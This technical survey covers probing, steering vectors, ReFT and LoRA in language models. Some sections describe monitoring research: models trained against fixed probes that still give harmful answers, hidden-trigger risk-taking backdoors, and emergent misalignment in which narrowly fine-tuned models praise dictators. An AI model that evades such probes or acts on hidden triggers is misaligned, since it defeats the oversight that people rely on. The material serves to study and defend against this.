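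Their measure, the *normalised indirect effect*, starts from the probability the model gives to "true" minus the probability it gives to "false". If this difference is −0.6 on average for false statements, 0.6 for true ones, and 0.3 for false ones after the intervention, the effect is

(0.3 − (−0.6)) / (0.6 − (−0.6)) = 0.75

An effect of 0 means the intervention changed nothing, and 1 means the model judged false statements as it normally judges true ones. Marks and Tegmark got the largest effects from the *mass-mean* direction, which runs from the average activation for false statements to the average for true ones. This direction classified statements less accurately than logistic regression on a Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights, but about as accurately on larger models. They concluded that linear representations of truth become clearer as models grow.

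The intervention is much better evidence than classification accuracy that the model uses the direction a probe finds, because it changes the model's own answers. But it does not fully resolve Levinstein and Herrmann's objection. If the test statements don't separate truth from common belief, a direction for what people commonly believe could also move the model's answer from "false" to "true".

### From detecting to steering

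*Inference-time intervention* (Li and colleagues, 2023) uses probes to decide where to change a model. As Bajwa and Poesio describe it, the method trains a logistic regression probe on the output of every attention head to distinguish true statements from false ones. It selects the heads whose probes are most accurate on separate data and shifts those heads' outputs in the direction associated with true statements while the model runs.

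Li and colleagues compared three directions for the shift: the weights of the logistic regression probe, the direction from contrast-consistent search, and the difference between the class averages. The difference between averages worked best by a wide margin, so the probes were more useful for finding the right heads than for supplying the direction.

The best direction for detecting a class can differ from the best direction for steering toward it. Suppose the average activations of two classes differ by (2, 1), and that within each class the first entry has a variance of 4 and the second a variance of 0.25. If the entries are normally distributed and independent within each class, the best linear classifier divides each difference by the variance, which gives w = (0.5, 4). The classifier relies mainly on the second entry because it is less noisy. But steering an activation from one class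 to resemble the other requires a shift of (2, 1), which mostly changes the first entry.

Bajwa and Poesio tested whether this split between detecting and steering holds for three behaviours of a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion weights: deception, recognising high-stakes situations, and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false claim). They trained logistic regression and mass-mean probes with several ways of pooling tokens, tested them as detectors, and then added three of the probes' directions to the model's activations. Adding one unit of a direction moved the average activation without the behaviour to the average activation with it.

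Logistic regression with mean pooling was the best detector of high-stakes situations on a new dataset, with an AUC of 0.774 against 0.737 for mass-mean. But as expected, its direction had less effect on the model than the mass-mean direction. When the researchers added two units of each, the normalised indirect effect was 0.32 for logistic regression and 1.34 for mass-mean. The results for deception showed the same pattern less clearly.

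The pattern reversed for sycophancy. A mass-mean probe on the last token was the best detector (AUC 0.879), but the direction from a logistic regression probe with attention pooling steered best. This may be because the sycophantic and honest replies were nearly identical until the final words, so averaging over all tokens diluted the difference, while attention pooling could concentrate on the word that mattered. The researchers did not try steering with the last-token direction, so the mass-mean direction might have steered better with different pooling.

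The best layer for detection was not always the best for steering. High-stakes situations were easiest to detect in layer 20 of 32, but steering had the largest effect in layers 6 to 10. Inference-time intervention uses probe accuracy to choose which attention heads to modify. Choosing layers the same way would have missed layers 6 to 10.

The indirect effect measures only how the model answers a yes-or-no question about a conversation. Bajwa and Poesio also let the steered model write its own replies, and had another language model score from 1 to 10 how strongly they showed the behaviour. On the new high-stakes dataset, the strongest mass-mean steering raised this score only from 1.7 to 2.4. On sycophancy, adding one unit of the mass-mean direction raised it from about 1 to 9.4, but the replies became much less coherent and the indirect effect was negative. A direction can therefore change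 how a model judges a behaviour without producing the behaviour, or the reverse.

Bajwa and Poesio compared the methods on one fairly small model, generated 24 replies for each setting and didn't check the scores against human ratings. They also chose the layers with mass-mean probes, which slightly favours that method. The sycophancy result still shows that logistic regression isn't always the better detector and that mass-mean doesn't always give the better steering direction.

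### Training a model against a probe

A probe can also supply the loss for fine-tuning. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) used probes for harmful and dishonest text to train LoRA adapters, with no examples of good answers to imitate. The harmfulness probes learned from 750 harmful and 750 harmless answers. At each training step, the model wrote answers to new prompts, and the probe scored every token of them. With a single probe, the loss for a token with score z was

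max(0, 1 + z)

where a positive z means that the probe detects the unwanted property. A token with a score of 1.5 adds 2.5 to the sum, one with −0.4 adds 0.6, and one with −2 adds nothing. The training loss averages this over all tokens and adds a penalty for changing the model's answers to ordinary requests.

The researchers compared fixed probes with probes that they kept updating as the model changed. They also tried groups of 16 probes, which flag a token if any one probe does. For harmfulness, they used a Llama model whose tendency to refuse had been removed and a Mistral model that had never learned to refuse. For honesty, they used a Qwen3 model with 14 billion weights.

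With fixed probes, the loss fell to zero, but the models still gave harmful answers, and their score on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1 stayed above 0.40. A probe's output is therefore not reliable evidence of improvement once the model has trained against that probe. Updated probes did reduce harmful answers. They also raised Qwen3's honesty score, which measures whether the model contradicts its stated beliefs under pressure, from 0.47 to 0.63 with one linear probe and to 0.75 with a group of 16. The researchers chose model versions that kept at least 95 per cent of their general performance.

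To test whether the properties were still decodable, they trained new linear probes on the finished models. The table gives the new probes' AUC on answers that were not in their training data.

| Model and property | Before training | After training with one linear probe | After training with 16 nonlinear probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, harmfulness | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Llama, harmfulness | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
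| Qwen3, dishonesty | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

The new probes worked almost as well as before, so training against a probe did not erase the property from the activations. These figures come from the same kind of answers used to train the probes, so they don't show how well a new probe would work on the model's own answers.

The loss also doesn't specify what a good answer looks like. The models trained against harmfulness explicitly refused at most 1 per cent of harmful requests, and more often reinterpreted a request as something harmless or wrote disrupted text. The honesty training did not have this side effect, and the Qwen3 model's answers remained coherent and relevant.

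Some researchers oppose any training against interpretability tools, because a model might stop showing the signs that the tools detect while its behaviour stays the same. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz has called such training "the most forbidden technique". Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, considers it reasonable to study it. The results with fixed probes support the concern, but the results with updated probes show that, in at least these three models, training can improve behaviour and leave a property decodable. No one yet knows whether these results would hold under much longer or stronger training.

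## Steering vectors, ReFT and their relation to weight changes

Inference-time intervention, described in the last section, shifts activations in a fixed direction while the model runs. The simplest change of this kind adds a *steering vector*. A program replaces an activation h with

h + mv

where v is a fixed vector of the same length as h, and the multiplier m sets the strength and sign of the change. If v = (1, 2) and m = 2, the activation (5, 1) becomes (7, 5). With m = −2 it becomes (3, −3). The program usually changes the residual stream at one layer, at many or all token positions, and the weights stay frozen.

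### Vectors from contrasting inputs

One way to get v is to run the model on inputs that differ in the desired property and subtract one input's activations from the other's. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) used a single pair of prompts, such as one expressing love and one expressing hate. But two prompts usually differ in other ways, and those differences also end up in the vector.

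Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, reduced this noise by averaging over hundreds of pairs. Both prompts in a pair contain the same multiple-choice question, but one ends with the letter of the answer that shows a behaviour and the other with the letter of the opposite answer. If aᵢ⁺ and aᵢ⁻ are the activations at the two letters in pair i, and there are N pairs, the steering vector is

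v = (1/N) Σᵢ (aᵢ⁺ − aᵢ⁻)

Suppose we have two pairs, with activations (4, 1) and (2, 0) in the first and (3, 3) and (3, 0) in the second. The differences are (2, 1) and (0, 3), and their average is v = (1, 2). The average of the differences equals the difference of the averages, so v is the mass-mean direction from the previous section.

In tests on Llama 2 chat models, the researchers added the vector at every position after the user's prompt. On the 13-billion-weight model, they measured the average probability of the answer that matched each behaviour. For corrigibility (accepting changes to oneself), it was 0.57 without steering, 0.83 with m = 1 and 0.45 with m = −1. For sycophancy, it fell only from 0.63 to 0.60 with m = 1. On open questions, though, adding a sycophancy vector made the 7-billion-weight model praise a diet of only desserts, and subtracting it made the model advise against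 one.

Making a steering vector takes little compute because it needs no gradients. It took under five minutes on one graphics card, while fine-tuning on 1,000 examples took ten minutes on two. Large values of the multiplier m made the text worse, so Panickssery and colleagues kept m within a limited range.

Adding a fixed vector also shifts every activation by the same amount, regardless of how strongly the model already shows the behaviour, as *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) points out. If two activations measure 0 and 5 along v, adding 3 gives 3 and 8. The same multiplier can therefore be too weak for one input and too strong for another.

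### Vectors found by gradient descent

The other way to get v is to train it. As with a soft prompt, the gradient of the loss passes back through the frozen layers, and the optimizer updates only the vector. *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models* (2022) trained a separate vector z for each sentence x to maximise

Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₍<ₜ₎, z)

This is the log probability of the whole sentence when the vector is present. Later work trains one vector on many examples of a behaviour.

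Reinforcement learning can train steering vectors too. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) trained one vector per layer on mathematics problems and compared the results with full fine-tuning and rank-4 LoRA. The table shows GSM8K accuracy in per cent.

| Model | Before training | Steering vectors | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
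| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 66.0 | 87.2 | 85.4 | 87.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.1 | 70.4 | 74.2 | 76.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 29.3 | 79.9 | 85.4 | 86.5 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.6 | 73.8 | 76.5 | 78.9 |

For a Llama model with 32 layers and a stream of 4,096 numbers, the vectors contain only 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 parameters. Sinii and colleagues take the vectors' success as evidence that reinforcement learning strengthens skills the model already has. The argument depends on their assumption that a vector cannot create a new skill. Some of the gain may come from learning the answer format. An answer earned a reward only if it was in a box, and two of the models scored about 1 per cent or less before training.

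A follow-up, *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues, 2025), reports that the last layer's vector acts mostly on the first word of the answer, making it more likely to be "To" or "Step".

### Steering compared with prompting and fine-tuning

*AxBench*, by Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), compares methods for detecting 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, in text and for making a model write about them. Another language model gives each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so an answer rated 0 on any of them scores 0. The scores below are averages over two layers in each of two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion weights.

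| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Written prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | – | 0.741 |
| LoRA | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe's direction | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Trained steering vector | 0.912 | 0.026 |

The probe's direction detected concepts as well as the difference between averages but was much worse for steering, as one would expect from the two-class example in the previous section. ReFT-r1 trains one direction for both purposes, combining the loss on the model's text with a penalty on weak detections. It steered more than twice as well as the difference between averages. (The next part explains LoReFT.)

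The very low score for trained vectors came from the training method. In *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) trained the multiplier together with the vector instead of fixing it at 1. At layer 10 of the smaller Gemma model, this raised the score from 0.072 to 0.736, above the 0.698 of a written prompt. Based on their analysis, they recommend a learning rate for the vector that shrinks with the square root of the model's width, and one for the multiplier that grows with it. On the larger Gemma model, prompts still scored higher, at 1.075 against 0.821.

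Steering at every token can badly damage other abilities. Bao and colleagues tested this by adding vectors for unrelated concepts to a Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion weights while it solved GSM8K problems. Its accuracy fell from 97.0 to 6.6 per cent. When they trained vectors for four prompt tokens, two at the start and two at the end, accuracy was 78.2 per cent, and the steering score on ordinary instructions rose from 0.919 to 1.049. A written prompt asking for the concept left accuracy at 93.4 per cent.

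### ReFT

*Representation fine-tuning* (ReFT) trains small functions that edit chosen activations of a frozen model. Wu, Arora and colleagues introduced it in *ReFT* (2024). Each edit has a function, a layer and a set of token positions. The main version, low-rank linear subspace ReFT (LoReFT), replaces h with

h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh)

The parts of the formula are:

- R is an r × d matrix whose rows have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another. Rh is a list of r numbers that measure h along these directions.
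- W is another r × d matrix, unrelated to the model's frozen weights, and b is a list of r numbers. Wh + b gives the values that the r measurements should have after the edit.
- Wh + b − Rh is the difference between the new values and the old ones.
- Rᵀ turns this difference back into a vector of length d, which the program adds to h.

Training sets R, W and b. Suppose that d = 2, r = 1, R = (0, 1), W = (2, 0) and b = 1. R selects the second number of h, and the edit replaces it with twice the first number plus 1. The activation (3, 5) becomes (3, 7), and so does (3, 8), because this W gives the second number a weight of 0. The change LoReFT makes can therefore depend on the activation, unlike the addition of a fixed vector.

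LoReFT's formula comes from experiments on how models work. To test whether some directions carry a property, researchers run a model on one input and replace the components of its activation h along those directions with the components of an activation s from another input. The result is h + Rᵀ(Rs − Rh). LoReFT replaces Rs with the trained expression Wh + b.

A rank-8 edit of a stream with 4,096 numbers has 2 × 8 × 4,096 + 8 = 65,544 parameters. One such edit in each of 32 layers brings the total to about 2.1 million parameters, or 0.031 per cent of a model with 6.7 billion weights. LoRA usually needs more because it adds a separate adapter to each of several matrices in every layer. The table compares the two methods in the original experiments.

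| Task | Model | LoRA score | LoReFT score | LoRA parameters | LoReFT parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common sense | LLaMA 7B | 74.7 | 80.2 | 0.826% | 0.031% |
| Common sense | Llama 3 8B | 80.8 | 86.6 | 0.700% | 0.026% |
| Arithmetic | LLaMA 7B | 46.9 | 42.6 | 0.826% | 0.031% |
| Arithmetic | LLaMA 13B | 51.1 | 49.6 | 0.670% | 0.025% |
| Following instructions | Llama 2 7B | 81.5 | 85.6 | 0.125% | 0.004% |
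| GLUE | RoBERTa base | 84.7 | 84.2 | 0.239% | 0.015% |

LoReFT did better on commonsense reasoning and instruction following, but worse on arithmetic, where the model has to write out its reasoning. The edits applied only to some tokens at the start and end of the prompt, and the researchers suggest that their effect weakens as the answer gets longer.

The LoRA scores came from earlier publications, so some of LoReFT's lead may be due to poorly tuned baselines. In a 2026 comparison described below, which tuned the learning rate for each configuration, ReFT's average score was lower than LoRA's on all four models.

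### One formula for the changes

At a single linear layer, all these methods can be written as a vector added to the output. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, derive this for fine-tuning, LoRA and steering vectors. With h now standing for the layer's input, the frozen layer computes W₀h + b₀. If full fine-tuning changes the matrix by ΔW and the constant by Δb, the output changes by

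(W₀ + ΔW)h + (b₀ + Δb) − (W₀h + b₀) = ΔWh + Δb

LoRA restricts ΔW to a product BA and usually leaves b₀ unchanged, so with a scaling of 1 it adds BAh to the layer's output. A steering vector leaves the matrix unchanged and adds the constant mv. The table gives the number of trained values for a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs.

| Method | Vector added to the output | Trained values |
|---|---|---|
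| Full fine-tuning | ΔWh + Δb | 16,781,312 |
| LoRA, rank 8 | BAh | 65,536 |
| Steering vector | mv | 4,096 |
| Linear probe | 0 | 4,097 |

A probe adds nothing because its prediction never returns to the forward pass.

LoReFT also fits the pattern, although it acts directly on the residual stream, which has no weight matrix of its own. Rearranging its formula shows that it adds

Rᵀ(W − R)h + Rᵀb

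The first term has the same form as BAh, with Rᵀ as B and W − R as A, and the second is a constant. If W = R, only the constant remains and LoReFT becomes a steering vector.

The adapter in the earlier 2×2 example adds the input's first number to the output's second number. The table compares this adapter with the steering vector (0, 3).

| Input | Output with the adapter | Output with the vector |
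|---|---|---|
| (3, 5) | (3, 8) | (3, 8) |
| (1, 5) | (1, 6) | (1, 8) |

The vector and the adapter agree only when the first number of the input is 3. No constant vector can match the adapter on both inputs, because the adapter adds (0, 3) to one and (0, 1) to the other. An adapter can't always match a vector either. For the input (0, 0), BAh is zero whatever B and A are, while the vector still adds (0, 3).

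These formulas compare outputs for the same h, but when a method changes several layers, the later ones also receive different inputs. Even adding the same vector to every activation can affect different texts differently, because the later nonlinear layers respond to the whole activation.

A soft prompt acts through attention, so the vector it adds varies with how much attention the prompt receives and can't be written as a matrix times h. In the earlier example of a single attention head, the same prefix position changed the output by (0.7, 0.8) when it received half of the attention and by (0.14, 0.16) when it received a tenth. A steering vector would add the same vector in both cases.

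### What happens as the strength increases

Multiplying the added vector by m varies the strength of any of these changes. Xu and colleagues did this for steering vectors, LoRA adapters and trained changes to single weight matrices. They measured *preference*, the model's tendency toward a target concept, and *utility*, its ability to write a coherent answer that fits the request. For each question, they compared an answer that shows the concept with one that shows its opposite. If the model's losses on these answers are Lₚ and Lₙ, the preference score is Lₙ − Lₚ. Losses of 20 and 22 give a score of 2, which corresponds to a probability of 0.88 for the concept.

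The curves had similar shapes for all three methods. Preference rose roughly linearly with m and then levelled off. Utility was highest near m = 0 and fell as the change grew in either direction. Xu and colleagues think that a strong change pushes activations out of the region the later layers learned to handle. Their formula based on this idea fits the curves closely, but it has up to nine adjustable parameters, so the fit is weak evidence for the explanation.

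For simple concepts, a trained constant vector can do nearly as well as a change that depends on the input. On ten AxBench concepts, a Gemma 2 model with 9 billion weights scored 1.45 out of 2 with a trained vector, 1.52 with LoRA and 1.45 with a trained change to the weights, all trained with the same ordinary loss. A vector computed as the difference between average activations scored 1.06, so training the vector mattered much more than choosing between a vector and an adapter.

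### Steering before or after the MLP

Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, asked where an activation edit has to act to reproduce fine-tuning. They use "steering" for any edit to activations, including edits that depend on h. Their analysis starts from the gated MLP found in Llama, Gemma and Qwen models:

c = φ(W_g h) ⊙ (W_u h)

GLU(h) = W_d c

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying two vectors entry by entry, and φ is a simple nonlinear function. W_g and W_u produce the hidden vector c, and W_d maps it back to the width of the stream.

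A first-order expansion estimates the effect of a small change from the slope of the function and ignores terms that contain products of small changes. Let s = φ′(W_g h) ⊙ (W_u h), where φ′ is the slope of φ. If steering changes the MLP's input by Δh, its output changes by approximately

W_d [ s ⊙ (W_g Δh) + φ(W_g h) ⊙ (W_u Δh) ]

If fine-tuning changes the three matrices instead, the output changes by approximately

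W_d [ s ⊙ (ΔW_g h) + φ(W_g h) ⊙ (ΔW_u h) ] + ΔW_d c

The bracketed parts match if W_g Δh equals ΔW_g h and W_u Δh equals ΔW_u h. The last term, ΔW_d c, has no counterpart in the steering formula because it comes from changing the matrix that maps c to the output, and steering before the MLP can change only c.

A small example shows both parts. Let h be the single number 2, let W_g = W_u = 1, and let φ leave positive numbers unchanged. Then c = 2 × 2 = 4, and with W_d = (1, 0)ᵀ the output is (4, 0). Raising W_g and W_u to 1.05 changes c to 2.1 × 2.1 = 4.41, and adding 0.1 to h has the same effect. But changing W_d to (1, 0.1)ᵀ gives the output (4, 0.4), which no change to h can produce, because the original W_d always makes the second number zero. Adding (0, 0.4) to the MLP's output does produce it.

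The limitation is weaker in a real model, where W_d has more columns than rows and can usually produce an output in any direction. For a particular input, there is often a Δh that imitates the missing term. But the right Δh would depend on the input in a complicated way, so a constant or simple linear edit would not generally work.

The approximation also fails for large changes. Adding 0.1 to h raises c by 0.41, close to the first-order estimate of 0.4, but adding 2 raises c by 12, while the estimate is 8. Adila and colleagues acknowledge that their link between weight changes and activation edits holds only locally.

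### Steering after the whole block

Adding an edit to the MLP's output solves the problem of the missing term, but Adila and colleagues recommend *post-block steering*, which edits the residual stream after the model has added the MLP's output to it. Adding a constant vector gives the same sum at either place. The choice matters only when the edit depends on its input, because an edit of the MLP's output can use only that output, while a post-block edit can also use what attention and earlier layers have added to the stream. For example, if the MLP's output is always zero, an edit that depends only on that output is constant.

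In a Llama 3.2 model, the MLP's output was 40 to 70 per cent as large as the whole block's output. The researchers infer that an edit limited to the MLP misses much of what fine-tuning changes. The evidence is indirect because it compares the sizes of activations rather than how much fine-tuning changed them.

For any one input, the edit that exactly reproduces a fine-tuned model is simply the difference between the two models' streams. A practical method has to approximate this difference with a small function. Adila and colleagues used

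h + W₂ φ(W₁h)

at every layer, with W₁ reducing h to r numbers and W₂ mapping them back to length d. In the main experiments r was 8 and φ left its input unchanged, so the edit added W₂W₁h, the same form as a LoRA update. The edits had 0.04 per cent as many parameters as the model for the three smaller models, and 0.02 per cent for the largest. Six tests covered common sense, mathematics and long lists of nested operations. The paper puts the average accuracy within 0.2 to 0.9 per cent of full fine-tuning.

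The table gives the average difference from full fine-tuning in percentage points. The last column is for constant steering vectors, which had at most 0.003 per cent as many parameters as the model.

| Model | LoRA | ReFT | Post-block edits | Constant vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −2.2 | −6.5 | −0.2 | −2.6 |
| Gemma 3 1B | −1.7 | −10.9 | −0.7 | −4.7 |
| Qwen3 4B | +0.8 | −4.7 | −0.9 | −3.4 |

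On Llama 3.1 8B, constant vectors scored 1.7 points below full fine-tuning, and LoRA scored 0.1 above it. Adila and colleagues describe post-block steering as consistently better than LoRA, but on Qwen3 it scored 1.7 points lower. The results are stronger evidence that a small edit to activations can come close to full fine-tuning. They don't show that the edit's location is the reason, because the method also edits every layer, and the researchers acknowledge that they didn't fully separate the two factors.

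Post-block steering also worked with reinforcement learning. A small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 solved 10.2 per cent of GSM8K problems before training, 84.3 per cent with linear post-block edits and 81.5 per cent with LoRA. A nonlinear φ raised the score only to 84.7 per cent. The researchers see the success of linear edits as support for the first-order analysis, but linear edits can be large, so this doesn't show that the changes stayed small enough for the approximation to hold.

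### Why the two kinds of change are not interchangeable

Adila and colleagues also prove that weight changes and activation edits can produce different functions. The proof uses a simplified block that adds a nonlinear function F to its input:

x + W₂F(x)

The block outputs x + F(x). Fine-tuning W₂ changes F(x) but not the first x, which reaches the output without passing through any weights. A linear edit after the block multiplies the whole sum by a matrix, so it changes x and F(x) together. Combining the two methods lets one set each term separately.

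Take single numbers, with W₂ = 1 and F(x) = ReLU(x), which is zero for negative numbers. The block gives 2 for x = 1 and −1 for x = −1. Suppose the task is to return 2x:

- Fine-tuning gives x + a ReLU(x). For x = −1 this is −1 whatever a is, but the task requires −2.
- A linear edit gives k(x + ReLU(x)). The input 1 requires k = 1, and the input −1 requires k = 2.
- Both together give k(x + a ReLU(x)), which equals 2x when k = 2 and a = 0.

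The proof keeps F fixed. If training could also change F so that it passed x through unchanged, fine-tuning alone could solve this task. With more dimensions, x and F(x) may point in different directions, and a linear edit could then separate them, though it might need very large numbers.

This suggests training weights and activation edits together, but simply doing both brought little benefit. Early in training, the LoRA adapter and the activation edit learned nearly the same directions. Adila and colleagues therefore removed from W₂, now the output matrix of the activation edit, every direction that LoRA's matrix B could already produce. If the columns of V are perpendicular directions of length 1 that cover the outputs of B, the constrained matrix is

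(I − VVᵀ)W₂

With B = (0, 1)ᵀ, for example, an edit in the direction (2, 3) becomes one in the direction (2, 0).

The paper reports gains of up to 3.8 per cent from this joint training. The figure appears to come from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, on which a Llama model scored 88.5 per cent with joint training, 84.7 with rank-8 LoRA alone and 86.2 with the activation edit alone. The gain over the better of the two parts was therefore 2.3 points. Rank-16 LoRA, which has slightly more parameters than the joint method, scored 88.4. Over all nine combinations of model and dataset, rank-16 LoRA averaged 61.8 per cent and joint training 61.4. The combination can provably represent more functions, but these experiments give little reason to prefer it to a larger LoRA adapter.

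*First-Order Steering* (2026) applies the approximation in the opposite direction, calculating steering vectors from trained weight changes. It aims to control several behaviours at once, which is difficult with ordinary steering vectors but works well with merged weight changes. The paper bounds the approximation's error, and its vectors controlled single and combined behaviours more accurately than those from existing steering methods.

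## When a trained adapter acts as a steering vector

A LoRA adapter can add a different vector for every input, but a trained adapter may add the same one each time. In the earlier 2×2 example, if every input had 3 as its first number, the adapter would have the same effect as the steering vector (0, 3). Several studies have looked for this pattern in trained adapters, mostly in those that change a model's answers on topics far from the training data.

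### Conclusions missing from the training data

Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, studied models that draw on their fine-tuning data to answer a different kind of question. They trained adapters for Gemma 3, a model with 12 billion weights, on four tasks from earlier work:

- Risk: the model learns to pick the risky option in every scenario (or always the safe one). The test asks it to describe its own attitude to risk.
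- Cities: the model learns distances and directions between "City 12345" and real cities. The test asks which city it is and for other facts about it.
- Functions: the model learns to predict the outputs of a function with a random name, such as f(x) = 3x + 2. The test asks for the function in words or code.
- Hidden trigger: the model learns to take risks only when the prompt contains a trigger. The test asks whether it has one.

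The adapters had rank 64 and changed only the MLPs. An adapter on a single matrix in one layer often did as well as adapters on every layer's MLP matrices. For functions and cities, the adapters on every layer almost completely failed the test, while single-layer adapters had some success, probably because they overfitted less. A single-layer adapter is also easier to study, because it modifies the model in only one place.

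### Forty added vectors

For each task except the hidden trigger, the researchers ran the adapter on one training example and on an unrelated passage about Admiral Nelson. They recorded the vector it added at each of the last 20 tokens of each text, which gave 40 vectors and 780 pairs. The absolute cosine similarity was close to 1 for nearly every pair, so the vectors lay along almost the same line.

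A rank-1 adapter would pass this test automatically, because everything it adds lies along the single column of B. A rank-64 adapter can use 64 independent directions, so here the result is evidence about what the adapter learned. But the absolute value of cosine similarity ignores both sign and length. An adapter that adds (0, 3) to one input and (0, −1) to another would also pass, even though no constant vector equals both.

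### Extracted vectors and trained vectors

To test whether a constant strength is enough, Wang, Engels and colleagues replaced the adapter with a fixed vector. In one version, they scaled the 20 vectors from the training example to length 1 and averaged them to get a direction. They then set the vector's length to the average amount the adapter had added along that direction. For example, if an adapter adds (3, 4) at one token and (6, 8) at another, both vectors point along (0.6, 0.8), with lengths 5 and 10. The average length is 7.5, so the extracted vector is 7.5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (4.5, 6).

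The extracted vectors reproduced much of the adapter's effect. For the function f(x) = 3x + 2, they could match the adapter in early layers, but their results varied more and they generalised less well.

Vectors trained from scratch did at least as well as the adapters on the three tasks without a trigger, but the researchers chose by hand where each vector acted. For cities and functions, they added it only at the tokens of the code name, and for risk only at the last token before the answer. This gave the vectors an advantage, because an adapter acts at every token and has to learn where to make a difference.

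Wang, Engels and colleagues suggest that the model already represents the relevant concept, such as caution, and uses it for many purposes. Training pushes activations towards that representation, which also changes answers to questions outside the training data. For models trained to be safe, they multiplied the extracted vector by the unembedding matrix to see which tokens it favoured. The top ten included "cautious", "lowering" and words for reduction in several languages, but also "clarinet". For the Tokyo vector, the top tokens made no sense.

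### Different vectors with the same effect

Vectors trained for the same function from different random starts had low cosine similarity with one another. This suggests that training does not simply find the model's existing direction for a concept, since repeated runs should then give similar vectors.

The trained vectors also differed from the difference vectors obtained by subtracting the average activation for the code name from the average activation for the real name. These difference vectors worked well in early layers, but the vector trained for a function was no closer to that function's difference vector than to those of other functions. Many different vectors can evidently produce the same behaviour, so a vector that works is not necessarily the direction the model uses for the concept.

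On the hidden-trigger test, adapters and vectors both scored below the original model. Since the adapters failed too, the vectors' low score doesn't show that the task needs an input-dependent change. Both methods did learn the trained behaviour, taking risks with the trigger and avoiding them without it, with nearly perfect accuracy on new examples.

A constant vector can produce conditional behaviour by changing how much attention the last token gives to a trigger. Suppose the last token gives a score of 0 to the trigger and to ten other tokens, so the trigger gets 9 per cent of the attention. If the added vector changes the query so that the trigger's score rises to 3 and the others stay at 0, the trigger gets 67 per cent. When the text contains no trigger, the same vector leaves the attention weights unchanged. The trigger stopped working when the researchers restored the last token's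 original queries in all layers, which supports this explanation, though they call the evidence preliminary.

In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test with rank-1 adapters in a single layer. They trained models to take risks, to write insecure code, or to trick another player into saying a secret word, and then asked the models about these behaviours. The table gives the share of answers that showed awareness of the trained behaviour.

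| Method | Risk | Insecure code | Word "ring" | Word "spring" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank-1 adapter | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| Extracted vector | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Trained vector | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.61 |

A rank-1 adapter has a fixed direction by design, so this experiment mainly tests whether its strength needs to vary. A constant strength was nearly enough. The vectors for risk and insecure code had little in common, with cosine similarities between −0.27 and 0.19. Applying one task's vector to the other task gave shares of only 0.10 to 0.22.

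### Emergent misalignment

Narrow training can also make a model behave badly in general, which researchers call *emergent misalignment*. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, when models they had fine-tuned on insecure code praised dictators and recommended crimes in answer to unrelated questions. The effect largely disappeared when the researchers presented the same code as material for a security course.

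Turner and colleagues (2025) produced emergent misalignment with a single rank-1 adapter, as Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) describe in *An Emergent Mirage*. Turner's team used training data that included bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice about extreme sports.

Soligo and colleagues (2025) then compared the directions in which such training moves a model's activations (summarised in Nadaf, 2026, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*). Models trained on different datasets had nearly the same misalignment direction, with cosine similarities above 0.8 in all but four layers. Removing layer 24's direction from every layer lowered one model's rate of misaligned answers from 17 to 0.25 per cent. Removing the same direction from models trained on other data reduced their misalignment by 90 and 78 per cent.

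The rank-1 adapter, however, wrote in a direction that had a cosine similarity of only 0.04 with the misalignment direction, though this is still about 2.9 standard deviations above what a random direction would give. Removing the misalignment direction from the adapter's output lowered the misalignment rate only from 17 to 13 per cent. The two directions' effects became more alike in later layers, reaching a similarity of 0.42 by layer 40. Later layers seem to convert what the adapter adds into the direction that matters for behaviour. Comparing an adapter's column B with a vector taken from activations can therefore make two changes look unrelated when they have the same effect.

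Sinii and colleagues saw a similar drift in steering vectors for mathematics. A vector added at one layer shifted the next layer's activations almost uniformly, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to the average shift. But the shift soon became nearly perpendicular to the vectors they had trained for later layers.

Soligo and colleagues compared models that all came from one original model, so some agreement is unsurprising. *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (2026) extends the finding to four families of small models. After training on insecure code, each had a single direction that separated misaligned from ordinary activations.

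Nadaf tested whether such directions exist before fine-tuning. He ran an unmodified Qwen2.5 model with 14 billion weights on identical answers, preceded by a description of the speaker as either reckless or cautious. The differences in activations gave a small set of directions. Removing these directions throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero, while removing the same number of random directions had no effect. Adding the extracted directions to the original model's activations produced up to 45.4 per cent misaligned answers. These results support the idea that narrow training uses something already in the model. But removing the directions during fine-tuning stopped the model from learning the narrow task as well as the broad misbehaviour.

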